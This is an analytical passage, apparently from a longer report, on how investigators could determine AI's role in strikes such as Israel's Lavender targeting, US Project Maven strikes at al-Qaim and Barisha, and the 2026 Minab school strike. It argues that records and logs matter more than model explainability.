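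Simpler software would not have guaranteed better results either. Abraham reports that the army estimated the number of civilians in a house by taking the number of pre-war residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten was counted as five people. The calculation is easy to follow, but it left out families who had moved in for shelter. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

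Investigators could also judge the human checks without understanding the model. Andersin argues that checking only whether a target is male can never satisfy the principle of distinction. To apply that argument to a particular strike, an investigator would need logs of what the officer opened and how long he spent on it.

### What investigations have covered

The Israeli military (IDF) has a fact-finding mechanism that gathers information about incidents in which soldiers may have broken the law. It passes its findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The IDF told the Guardian that exceptional incidents are thoroughly examined.

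TRT Haber's summary of a 2026 investigation by +972 and Local Call suggests that the military examines few strikes. By August 2026 it had examined about 150 files, compared with tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had stood trial. Neither the summary nor the IDF's statements mention a case in which investigators examined a score from Lavender.

Examining exceptional incidents is also a poor way to find a fault in a scoring system. If the training data made rescue workers look like militants, an investigator who looked at one rescue worker's death might reasonably attribute it to bad luck, because the pattern would appear only across hundreds of cases.

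The military may not know whom it killed in many strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked afterwards whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check for junior militants marked with AI, to save time. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, and the officers moved on to the next target.

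According to TRT Haber, the army also recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had marked them. If so, nobody could use those records to measure Lavender's accuracy, because every mistake would appear as a success.

A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald found that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from analysts or from AI. A commander questioned later might therefore not know that software had contributed. The Post also describes an internal audit of the military's tools for processing Arabic, so the military has at least examined some of its own software.

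Andersin notes that a UN special rapporteur and a UN commission have both concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. That conclusion concerns conduct and intent over a whole campaign, so investigators can reach it without establishing why a system marked a particular man.

Researchers outside the military still depend heavily on officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their own study of Lavender in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026). Woodcock finds the officers credible because they had practical experience, the systems they describe are technically plausible, and their accounts would explain the destruction in Gaza. These reasons justify taking the officers seriously but cannot establish details such as the error rate.

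Rehak says the army lowered the threshold until it had enough targets for the aircraft and ammunition available, and concludes that the targets never had a real basis. B.'s account supports the claim about the threshold, but the conclusion goes too far, since a list with a moving threshold can still have many actual militants near the top.

### Evidence about individual strikes

Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used any of these tools. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the army used an AI tool to locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, before a strike. This links a tool to a named target, but locating a man is a different task from deciding that he is a militant. Abraham's sources also described strikes on named commanders and how many civilian deaths the army authorised in those strikes, but did not say that Lavender had nominated those men.

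The National investigated several strikes that survivors blamed on AI. In May 2024 a bomb killed Mohsen Obeid's parents and three sisters less than three minutes after two young men entered the floor below. A neighbour had seen the men and presumed they were fighters. The National writes that Israel's AI system had "almost certainly" given them a high suspicion score, but it does not produce a score or quote anyone who saw one. A drone operator who watched two suspected fighters walk into the building could have requested the same strike without Lavender.

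The paper's other cases rest on similar guesses. Ali, an IT technician, survived a strike on the rooftop where he was working. A friend suggested that an algorithm had flagged his encrypted connections and long hours online. Another family's currency exchange was hit twice, and they blamed Lavender and the Gospel after learning that an employee had been affiliated with Hamas. These explanations may be right, but the families had no way to check them.

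None of The National, Abraham or Human Rights Watch has published the records a reviewer would need to replay a recommendation for any of these strikes, or even a target's score. The military may have kept these records. If it has, secrecy is preventing a review of why Lavender or the Gospel nominated a target, and nobody has yet been able to test how far the model itself can be explained. Releasing the records would still not identify the people killed in houses that nobody checked after the bombing.

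## Al-Qaim 2024 and Barisha 2019: strikes with no public record of whether AI was used

The Israeli military denies using AI to predict who is a militant. A senior US official, by contrast, told a reporter that AI had helped find the targets for one night of air strikes. Two years later, journalists asked about a student killed in one of those strikes, and the US military could not say whether AI had played any part in that strike.

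### From 85 targets to one death

On 28 January 2024 an attack on a base in Jordan killed three American soldiers. Five days later the United States bombed Iranian forces and the militias they support at seven sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, quotes the military's announcement that aircraft had struck more than 85 targets with over 125 precision munitions. The strikes took about half an hour.

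Some of the bombs fell on al-Sikak, a residential part of al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons there. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, had stepped out of his house after hearing noise overhead. His brother said a missile hit a parked car a few metres from him. One Facebook post listed al-Rawi among a militia's dead, but most of the sources Airwars found, including people its researchers spoke to, said he did not belong to any armed group.

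Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that algorithms from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017, had helped to narrow down the targets for the strikes (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). These use computer vision to find and label objects in images. Moore stressed that Central Command used the algorithms to find possible targets, not to verify or attack them, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI.

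These remarks cover the operation as a whole and do not establish that Maven found any particular target. Analysts may have known about some of the militias' headquarters for years.

The military took most of a year to acknowledge any civilian deaths. On 31 December, CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force that fights Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, published its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), which attributed two civilian deaths to a US strike "near Al-Qaim, Iraq and al-Mayadeen, Syria". The two places have different grid references, so Airwars could not tell who had died where. In January 2025 a US Air Force general signed a two-line condolence letter to al-Rawi's family that named him but did not describe the strike. That July the Pentagon told Congress about only one death, of an adult man in Iraq, according to The Dallas Express.

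### "No indication" and "no way of knowing"

In March 2026 Airwars and The Independent published a joint investigation. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had taken place and there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The same spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

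Airwars calls this an apparent contradiction, but the answers are compatible if the investigators' files would not have mentioned AI even if it had been used. In that case, finding no indication of AI would not show whether anyone had used it. The Vincennes investigators similarly had no data from the ship's displays, but they did not treat this as evidence that the captain never used his console.

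Taken literally, "no way of knowing" is a strange thing to say about this strike, because it happened on the night of the operation, in one of the places the operation hit, and officials had a list of targets. Only two days later, *The US destroyed or damaged 84 of its 85 targets* (Liebermann and Bertrand, 2024) reported that a preliminary assessment had found all but one of them destroyed or functionally damaged. The military could therefore say what had happened to the targets, even though it apparently could not say how it had found them.

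Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, goes further in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), inferring that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence that led to a strike. She may be right, but the spokesperson was answering for the task force, while Moore worked at Central Command's headquarters, so the relevant logs may exist somewhere the task force's investigators never looked. The spokesperson may also have been unable to discuss classified records. If the record never existed, the military needs to start keeping one, but if another office had it, investigators only need the authority to ask for it and the habit of doing so.

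The spokesperson also told The Independent that there had been no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. Outsiders cannot judge this, because the military has not said what the missile that killed al-Rawi was aimed at. If it was aimed at a real weapons store that Maven had correctly identified, his death would have more to do with whether anyone checked for people in the street and how much risk to them the planners accepted. If a detector had instead mistaken the parked car for a rocket launcher, the detector would be central to the case.

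### What the assessments leave out

Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, some of them from a release of more than 1,000 to The New York Times. It reports that the assessments have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target. Some of them may be older than Maven, but the rules in force since then have not corrected the omission. The task force's list of what it will publish about a case covers the date, place, type and general purpose of the operation, and the harm to civilians. Neither that list nor the Pentagon's list of the minimum data that commands must keep includes software.

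The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images and runs Maven's computer vision, already labels intelligence produced by machines. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that these products now carry the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine analysed the image or distributed the product. Software fills in the details, so labelling takes no extra work from analysts. The agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said commanders need this information to assess a product and perhaps ask more questions about it.

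Even if the agency had introduced a label like this in time, it might not have covered al-Qaim. Whitworth was describing products that no person had touched, whereas the suggestions Moore described were checked by people. If an analyst accepts a suggestion and then writes an ordinary report, the label may not carry over. The agency would not release the template, so outsiders cannot check. To help a later review, the label would have to be carried over to the target's folder and stay there through vetting, approval and the strike. The review would also need the image, the software version and the threshold, which a label does not preserve.

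Dorsey argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike, and that commanders should be able to examine the intelligence behind it themselves.

### What Maven's detectors do

Engineers train a Maven detector on many images so that it can mark objects such as people, vehicles and buildings in new ones. The early detectors assessed each frame of a video separately. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, told Hendrix (2026) that a detector might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next. Its marks therefore flickered on and off and distracted the people watching. The developers also had to choose between outlining an object with a box and covering it with a blob, which could hide whether a man had a weapon on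 his shoulder.

These details matter to a review because a screenshot taken half a second later might show no detection, and a recording of the raw video would not show which parts of the image the marks had hidden from the operator.

The published accuracy figures are scattered and hard to compare. The earliest is in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites a Defense One report on the first weeks of use. The others come from Manson's book or from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an Intercept article that draws on the book.

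| Where and when | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, a week after combat trials began in December 2017 | About 80% accurate for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Somalia, early use from December 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, on Manson's book |
| New terrain and uncertain conditions, first generation of models | Below 30%, and at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept on Manson's book |
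| Desert where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, as in western Iraq; published in 2026 | Can fall below 30% | The Independent, citing US officials who spoke to Bloomberg |

"Accuracy" can mean at least two things here. Suppose footage contains 100 vehicles, and a detector draws 60 boxes, 45 on vehicles and 15 on rocks or sheds. Three quarters of its boxes are right, but it has found less than half of the vehicles. An investigator who suspects that a false detection led to a strike needs to know the share of boxes that were right. To judge whether the software overlooked a man standing beside a car, the investigator needs to know what share of the people present it usually finds. Only the Somalia figure clearly refers to the share of detections that were right.

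The figures also don't show that Maven made a mistake at al-Qaim. The Independent's main article on the case gives the 30% figure only for "some conditions", without mentioning deserts, and nobody has published a test on images of the town. Even training on local images may not be enough to make detections accurate. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but most of the early detections there were wrong.

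Maven was also sometimes better than human observers at finding people. During one live raid in Somalia, it found someone hiding in the bushes whom no human observer had seen. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes a test in which Maven found a man in less than a second, while a human observer needed 40 seconds.

Maven's developers also kept changing it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, during which soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm worse and worked with the developers to improve it. Early in the war in Ukraine, the military had companies retrain algorithms overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). These frequent updates probably improved the software, but if an investigator runs today's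 Maven on an image from February 2024, it might draw different boxes than the February 2024 version would have.

A log of what people did with the boxes would be just as useful. Moore told Bloomberg that people constantly check the AI's recommendations and that it is usually obvious when something is wrong. One officer instead described to Manson agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Both descriptions may be true of different teams or nights. For a single strike, a record of how long the analyst looked at the image before accepting would help show which description was more accurate.

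### The vehicle at Barisha

On an October night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, helicopters fired on a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound. A man named Barakat was in it with two friends, on his way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

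Shabibi writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi presents this as the vehicle Barakat was in. The time and place fit, but the military has not confirmed it.

The military rejected Barakat's claim that its forces had wrongly harmed him and his friends. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) points out that Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book. For more than six years, outside reviewers had no reason to ask about a detector. They would have struggled to get an answer anyway because, according to Kraus, the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information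 requests for years. Reviewers inside the Pentagon may have known about Maven, but nothing they have published shows whether they did.

If Shabibi's account is right, the detector correctly reported a vehicle. The disputed judgement was that the vehicle was a threat, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this judgement came from Maven. A faithful explanation of the detection might point to the shape of the roof or the heat of the engine, but it would not explain why the commander thought the men inside were coming to fight.

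Maven may still have been a cause of the deaths, because without the detection the vehicle might have driven on unnoticed. A review would need to establish when the detection appeared, who saw it, what they told the commander, and how long anyone watched the vehicle before the helicopters fired. It would also need to establish whether the team understood that a detection meant only "vehicle", because someone who hears that the AI has found something during a raid on the world's most wanted terrorist could easily take it to mean more.

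### What the Somalia figures can and cannot tell

Another approach is to compare many strikes from before and after the military began using AI. Airwars did this for Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the project chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
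|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but with numbers that small, the difference could be due to chance alone.

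The rules had also changed in late March 2017, when President Trump signed a directive that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The directive gave commanders more freedom to attack, as The War Horse recounts. Before that, they had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, whether or not Maven was used.

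Airwars could partly separate these effects by comparing the eight months between the directive and Maven's arrival with the months that followed. But the special operators at Baledogle found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, so some of the strikes that Airwars counts as "after Maven" may have taken place without it.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same figures are not good evidence that Maven increased harm either. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, which the military keeps secret. The military's own casualty figures would be little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia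 over more than a decade.

Maven's supporters need the missing information as much as its critics do. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The military had not used Maven for it, and a member of the Maven team argued that the victims would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim against the record of strikes without knowing which ones used AI.

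The published findings on the al-Qaim and Barisha strikes do not show whether anyone used an AI system or, if so, what it showed them. No investigator has yet publicly asked why a detector marked a particular object, so the difficulty of explaining neural networks has not yet held up either inquiry. For al-Qaim, a note in each target's file of who or what first found it would have been enough to show al-Rawi's family whether AI was involved.

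## The Minab school strike of 2026

The US military could not say whether anyone had used AI in the strike that killed a student at al-Qaim. Two years later, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. This time, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said staff had used AI and relied on it too much. They also described a database entry that was already years out of date when someone fed it into the software.

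### Two hits on a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School during morning classes. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the first munition hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. These details come from *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), a summary of the mission's report by the human rights outlet YAC News.

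Nobody has established a final death toll. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure, but Western reports differ on what it covers. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as 168 children and 14 adults, while the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says 168 people in all.

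The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, though the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile diving into the naval base, and Just Security says the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. In May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The missile fragments that Iran's state broadcaster photographed on a table outside the school are weaker evidence. They look like parts of a Tomahawk, but KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* notes that they could have come from the base next door.

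### An entry that nobody corrected

Much of the inside information about the strike comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on accounts from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

The school's land was once part of the base. A satellite image from 2013 shows a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

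In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who planned strikes. According to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), analysts reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

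That database is the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" entry, as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* explains, and Central Command created the strike coordinates from the agency's outdated information. The agency built MIDB in the 1980s, and the database still depends heavily on people typing in changes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and government auditors flagged long-standing problems in 2020.

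Reports disagree about the age of the information. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, recounts that CNN's sources said the data on the base was more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. Both could be right if one figure refers to the written entry and the other to a picture, but they would suggest different mistakes. Information from before 2016 might predate the fence. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch, which commercial satellites had photographed the year before. If planners had such an image, its age does not explain the error, and a review would need to find out whether anyone looked at it or only read the label.

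The nature of the mistake also depends on what the entry covered. The Decoder reports that the US had classified the school building itself as a naval facility, whereas CNN's account mostly concerns an entry for the base. The Guards still used the base. In an image from December 2025, Amnesty International (2026) identified new gates, extended walls and two probable new guard positions there. If one entry covered the whole compound, "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" was still correct for most of it, and the mistake was including the school within its boundary. An analyst could have rechecked that entry, confirmed that the Guards were still there and left the school inside it.

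### Warnings without a recheck

Some of the Pentagon's target records carried warnings that they were out of date. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report from July in which three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

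Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a fuller Romanian account of the same report, explains that if the system marked a record as old, a senior officer had to approve the site before it could go on the target list. Meanwhile, analysts were trying to update records on thousands of potential targets. They started with those they thought most dangerous to American forces and most likely to be hit first, such as missile sites and aircraft. They had mostly finished these when the bombing began, but many records on fixed sites were still old.

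A warning that a record is old does not show that the building is now a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, commanders had no reason to single out Minab. They could either order a recheck of every entry or accept that some would be wrong.

A recheck would have been a large job, but perhaps a feasible one. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing one entry with a recent satellite image takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 entries in a 40-hour week. According to the senators' letter, the administration had spent weeks planning the war. However, the analysts would have needed to check more than 1,000 entries, because they could not have known which sites commanders would choose.

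Other safeguards were optional, including vetting by intelligence agencies. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that nobody has said whether it asked for this vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip the vetting for the opening day of a campaign.

Central Command's civilian harm team did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people (16 by another count) to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the review didn't happen because of the staff shortage and a decision to keep the team out of planning. These reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory, and they included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Someone doing that with a recent image would probably have noticed a playground. But even a team of ten would have had about 100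 sites each to examine for the first day alone. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts.

### What Maven did, and what staff expected from it

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, merges more than 150 data inputs and is a much broader product than the Project Maven detectors. In the planning for Iran, it came after the initial intelligence gathering and before the later human reviews.

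Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, still under its old classification. The Guards' navy was a high priority for Central Command, and Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. The published accounts do not explain how Maven produced its recommendations or how much of the ranking came from a learned model.

In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this took several minutes. The faster process did not necessarily remove the check that would have saved the school, because deciding whether a naval base fits the aims of a war is a different task from checking that a building is still part of the base. But people who spend hours on a list have more chances to open a target's folder and look at the pictures. Maven also did not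 speed up the updating of old entries, which became the slowest part of the preparations.

Earlier press reports, summarised by The Decoder, said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean that Claude searched raw intelligence for new sites, sorted a list that analysts had already drawn up, or summarised existing records. The Minab site was already in the database, so Claude did not have to discover it. No published account establishes whether Claude ranked the site, wrote about it or handled its record at all. Amnesty International noted that Cooper confirmed in March that American forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data for the operations, but this does not show whether Claude was used for the Minab site.

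On AI, the officials mainly criticized the people using it. They said some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. Maven may have met the terms of its contract while its users believed it included a check that nobody had built. The Aegis system on the Vincennes also met its specification.

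Others blamed intelligence work. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

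Shanahan's explanation accounts for more of the known facts. The database was wrong years before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations, and analysts had several chances to correct it. If Central Command had compiled its list by hand from the same entries, it could easily have chosen the same building. But Maven may still have contributed, because a tired planner who wrongly believes that software has already checked the data has less reason to check it. Whether it did depends on how many people held that belief and whether any of them would otherwise have looked.

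The warnings in the target records complicate this. If Maven displayed them, it is hard to see why anyone would have treated the entry as current. If the warnings stayed in the older system when staff transferred the data, planners who saw none in Maven might have assumed the records were sound. Investigators could check both possibilities by examining the screens planners used and the training they received, but the published accounts do not include either.

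After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such a check was possible, but it might not have identified the school. To do so, it would have had to use the analyst's note from 2019, a recent image or an outside source. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps.

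Commanders could also override the new check, as they reportedly did with the old warnings. They would probably find that harder if the alert read "this building appears to be a school" than if it showed only that the record was ten years old.

### What the inquiries could see

The Pentagon, the UN mission and outside researchers all concluded that the United States had probably hit the school, but they had access to very different evidence.

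| | Pentagon investigation | UN mission | Journalists and rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Interviews with people from planners to launch crews; internal records | Interviews, satellite images, video, weapons analysis, Iranian statements | Satellite images, video, photographs of fragments, anonymous officials |
| Why the school became a target | Old intelligence, rushed planning, missing reviews and overreliance on AI, according to officials | Failure to update the databases and verify the target | Mostly what officials told them |
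| What Maven displayed | Nothing published | No published finding | Unknown |

The Pentagon began its formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation would include interviews with everyone involved. One of CNN's sources said officials had known within days how the mistake happened. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. Trump nevertheless said in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

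Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interview material, although commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The investigation went ahead, but the restriction defeated the purpose of a learning review.

The military also left out the standard third stage of the damage assessment. Analysts had completed the first two stages within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally studies all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it to do so. Cohen's sources said leaders feared another embarrassment like the agency's 2025 assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which had contradicted Trump's claims of success.

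An American official gave a different reason, saying that people with no connection to the agencies involved needed to investigate the strike. This reason has some merit because the Defense Intelligence Agency runs the database that contained the error. But investigators could have used the agency's analysis as evidence without letting the agency decide who was at fault, as one of Cohen's sources suggested.

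In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The elections have passed, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has released the findings. Congress was considering bills that would require the Pentagon to hand over the report. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of Iranian state media by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

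The UN mission published its report on 17 September. It had interviewed 73 people, but some may not have witnessed the bombing, because the report also covered Iran's violent suppression of protests. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, including direct hits on the centre of the school, and concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. Two hits on the middle of the same building are hard to explain as missiles aimed at the base that went astray.

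They also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Hegseth had alleged that Iranian forces launch attacks from schools and hospitals, but according to Newser his office offered no further evidence.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that American forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that this recklessness went beyond negligence. It did not conclude that they knew the building was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

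The inside accounts have different implications for that finding. A commander who approves a target despite a warning that the record is years out of date knows he is taking a risk, even if he does not know the building is a school. A planner who believes Maven has already screened out old records may be unaware of any risk, which looks more like negligence. Both kinds of failure may have occurred at Central Command. A criminal inquiry would need to establish who saw the warning and who approved the target, which a log of approvals should show. According to Shalev, the US government did not reply to the mission's three letters, so the mission probably had to use evidence from outside the military to infer what American commanders knew.

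Reuters' reports on the mission give puzzlingly different accounts of the intelligence behind the strike. An early version, published by The Straits Times as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, said that, according to the mission, the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. A later version, published by The Business Times as *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, instead describes a failure to update the databases in its passage on Minab. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described the site as a Guard facility and did not mention a commander.

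The database error remains the better-supported explanation, because the later version dropped the earlier version's claim and the Pentagon officials' account does not support it. If the claim was right, someone had recent intelligence about a person, and a review would have to examine where that intelligence came from. The old entry might then be only part of the explanation.

*Journalists and rights groups.* Within days, outside researchers identified the school, the likely weapon and the approximate time. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation a week after the strike, when neither the US nor Israel had claimed responsibility. An Israeli military spokesperson said the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area.

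Satellite images were less useful for working out the exact sequence. The UN mission counted seven detonation points, while Amnesty International said the attack hit 12 structures in the base as well as the school. The New York Times found that the base was hit again within about two hours, so the figures may differ because an image taken later in the day could show damage from more than one attack.

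The images are most useful as evidence of what the military could have known. Anyone who bought a picture of the site from 2018 or later could see signs of a school. An investigator without access to Maven can therefore judge that the mistake was avoidable. To find out why the military did not avoid it, journalists needed officials willing to talk.

### What an explanation of the ranking would have added

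In an invented example, Maven gives the site a priority score of 88 out of 100, and investigators apply feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. They find that 55 points come from the Guards' navy being listed as the owner, 20 from the type of facility and 13 from its distance to the Strait of Hormuz. Even if this explanation were perfectly faithful, investigators would learn only that the site ranked high because the database listed it as a Guard naval facility.

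They would then have to find out why it did, which the model could not show. They would need the history of the entry: who created it, which image they used, where they drew the boundary, who reviewed it later, and why the note from 2019 stayed in another system. Bloomberg's sources could describe much of this without explaining how Maven ranked anything.

That history would also be more useful for preventing another such strike. If engineers replaced Maven's ranking with a simple written rule that put Guard naval bases first, the rule would still select the school until someone corrected its entry. After that correction, even a model that nobody understood might not select the school.

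Investigators could test whether the old classification was decisive by running the same version of Maven on the stored inputs with the classification changed to "school". If the site disappeared from the list, that would be good evidence that it was. If the site stayed, perhaps because the ranking gave a lot of weight to the Guard buildings next door, then correcting the database would not be enough to protect other schools beside military bases. Investigators would then need to understand the model itself.

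Investigators could also change only the date of the entry. If a record from 2013 received the same score as one from the previous week, the ranking did not account for age, and the staff who expected Maven to detect old data were wrong about how it worked. If a language model summarised the record, investigators should compare the summary with the original, provided both were saved, to check whether it left out a warning.

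Analysts tried to start with the records of targets they expected commanders to hit first, and left many fixed sites until later. Yet Maven's recommendations for the first day included the Minab site, a fixed site whose entry nobody had corrected. Either the analysts did not have the list of recommendations, or it changed too late for them to use it. Knowing when Maven first recommended the site would help show which. If it was a week before the attack, Central Command had time to send the entry back to an analyst with a current satellite image. If it was only the night before, the schedule left almost no time for anyone to check the entry.

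## Police alerts: gunshot sensors and cameras that look for guns

American police officers can reach the location in an automated alert within a minute or two, which leaves no time to research it as analysts could have researched the entry for Minab. If the officers then use force, however, the public usually learns much more than it does after an air strike. Investigators have body-camera video, radio logs, witnesses they can interview and sometimes the alert itself. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle in these cases, so they show what reviewers ask about an alert when they can ask freely.

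### From a loud bang to a patrol car

ShotSpotter, the best-known system for detecting gunshots by sound, uses a network of microphones. In 2021 it covered 117 square miles of Chicago, the largest of about 100 cities that used it, according to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*.

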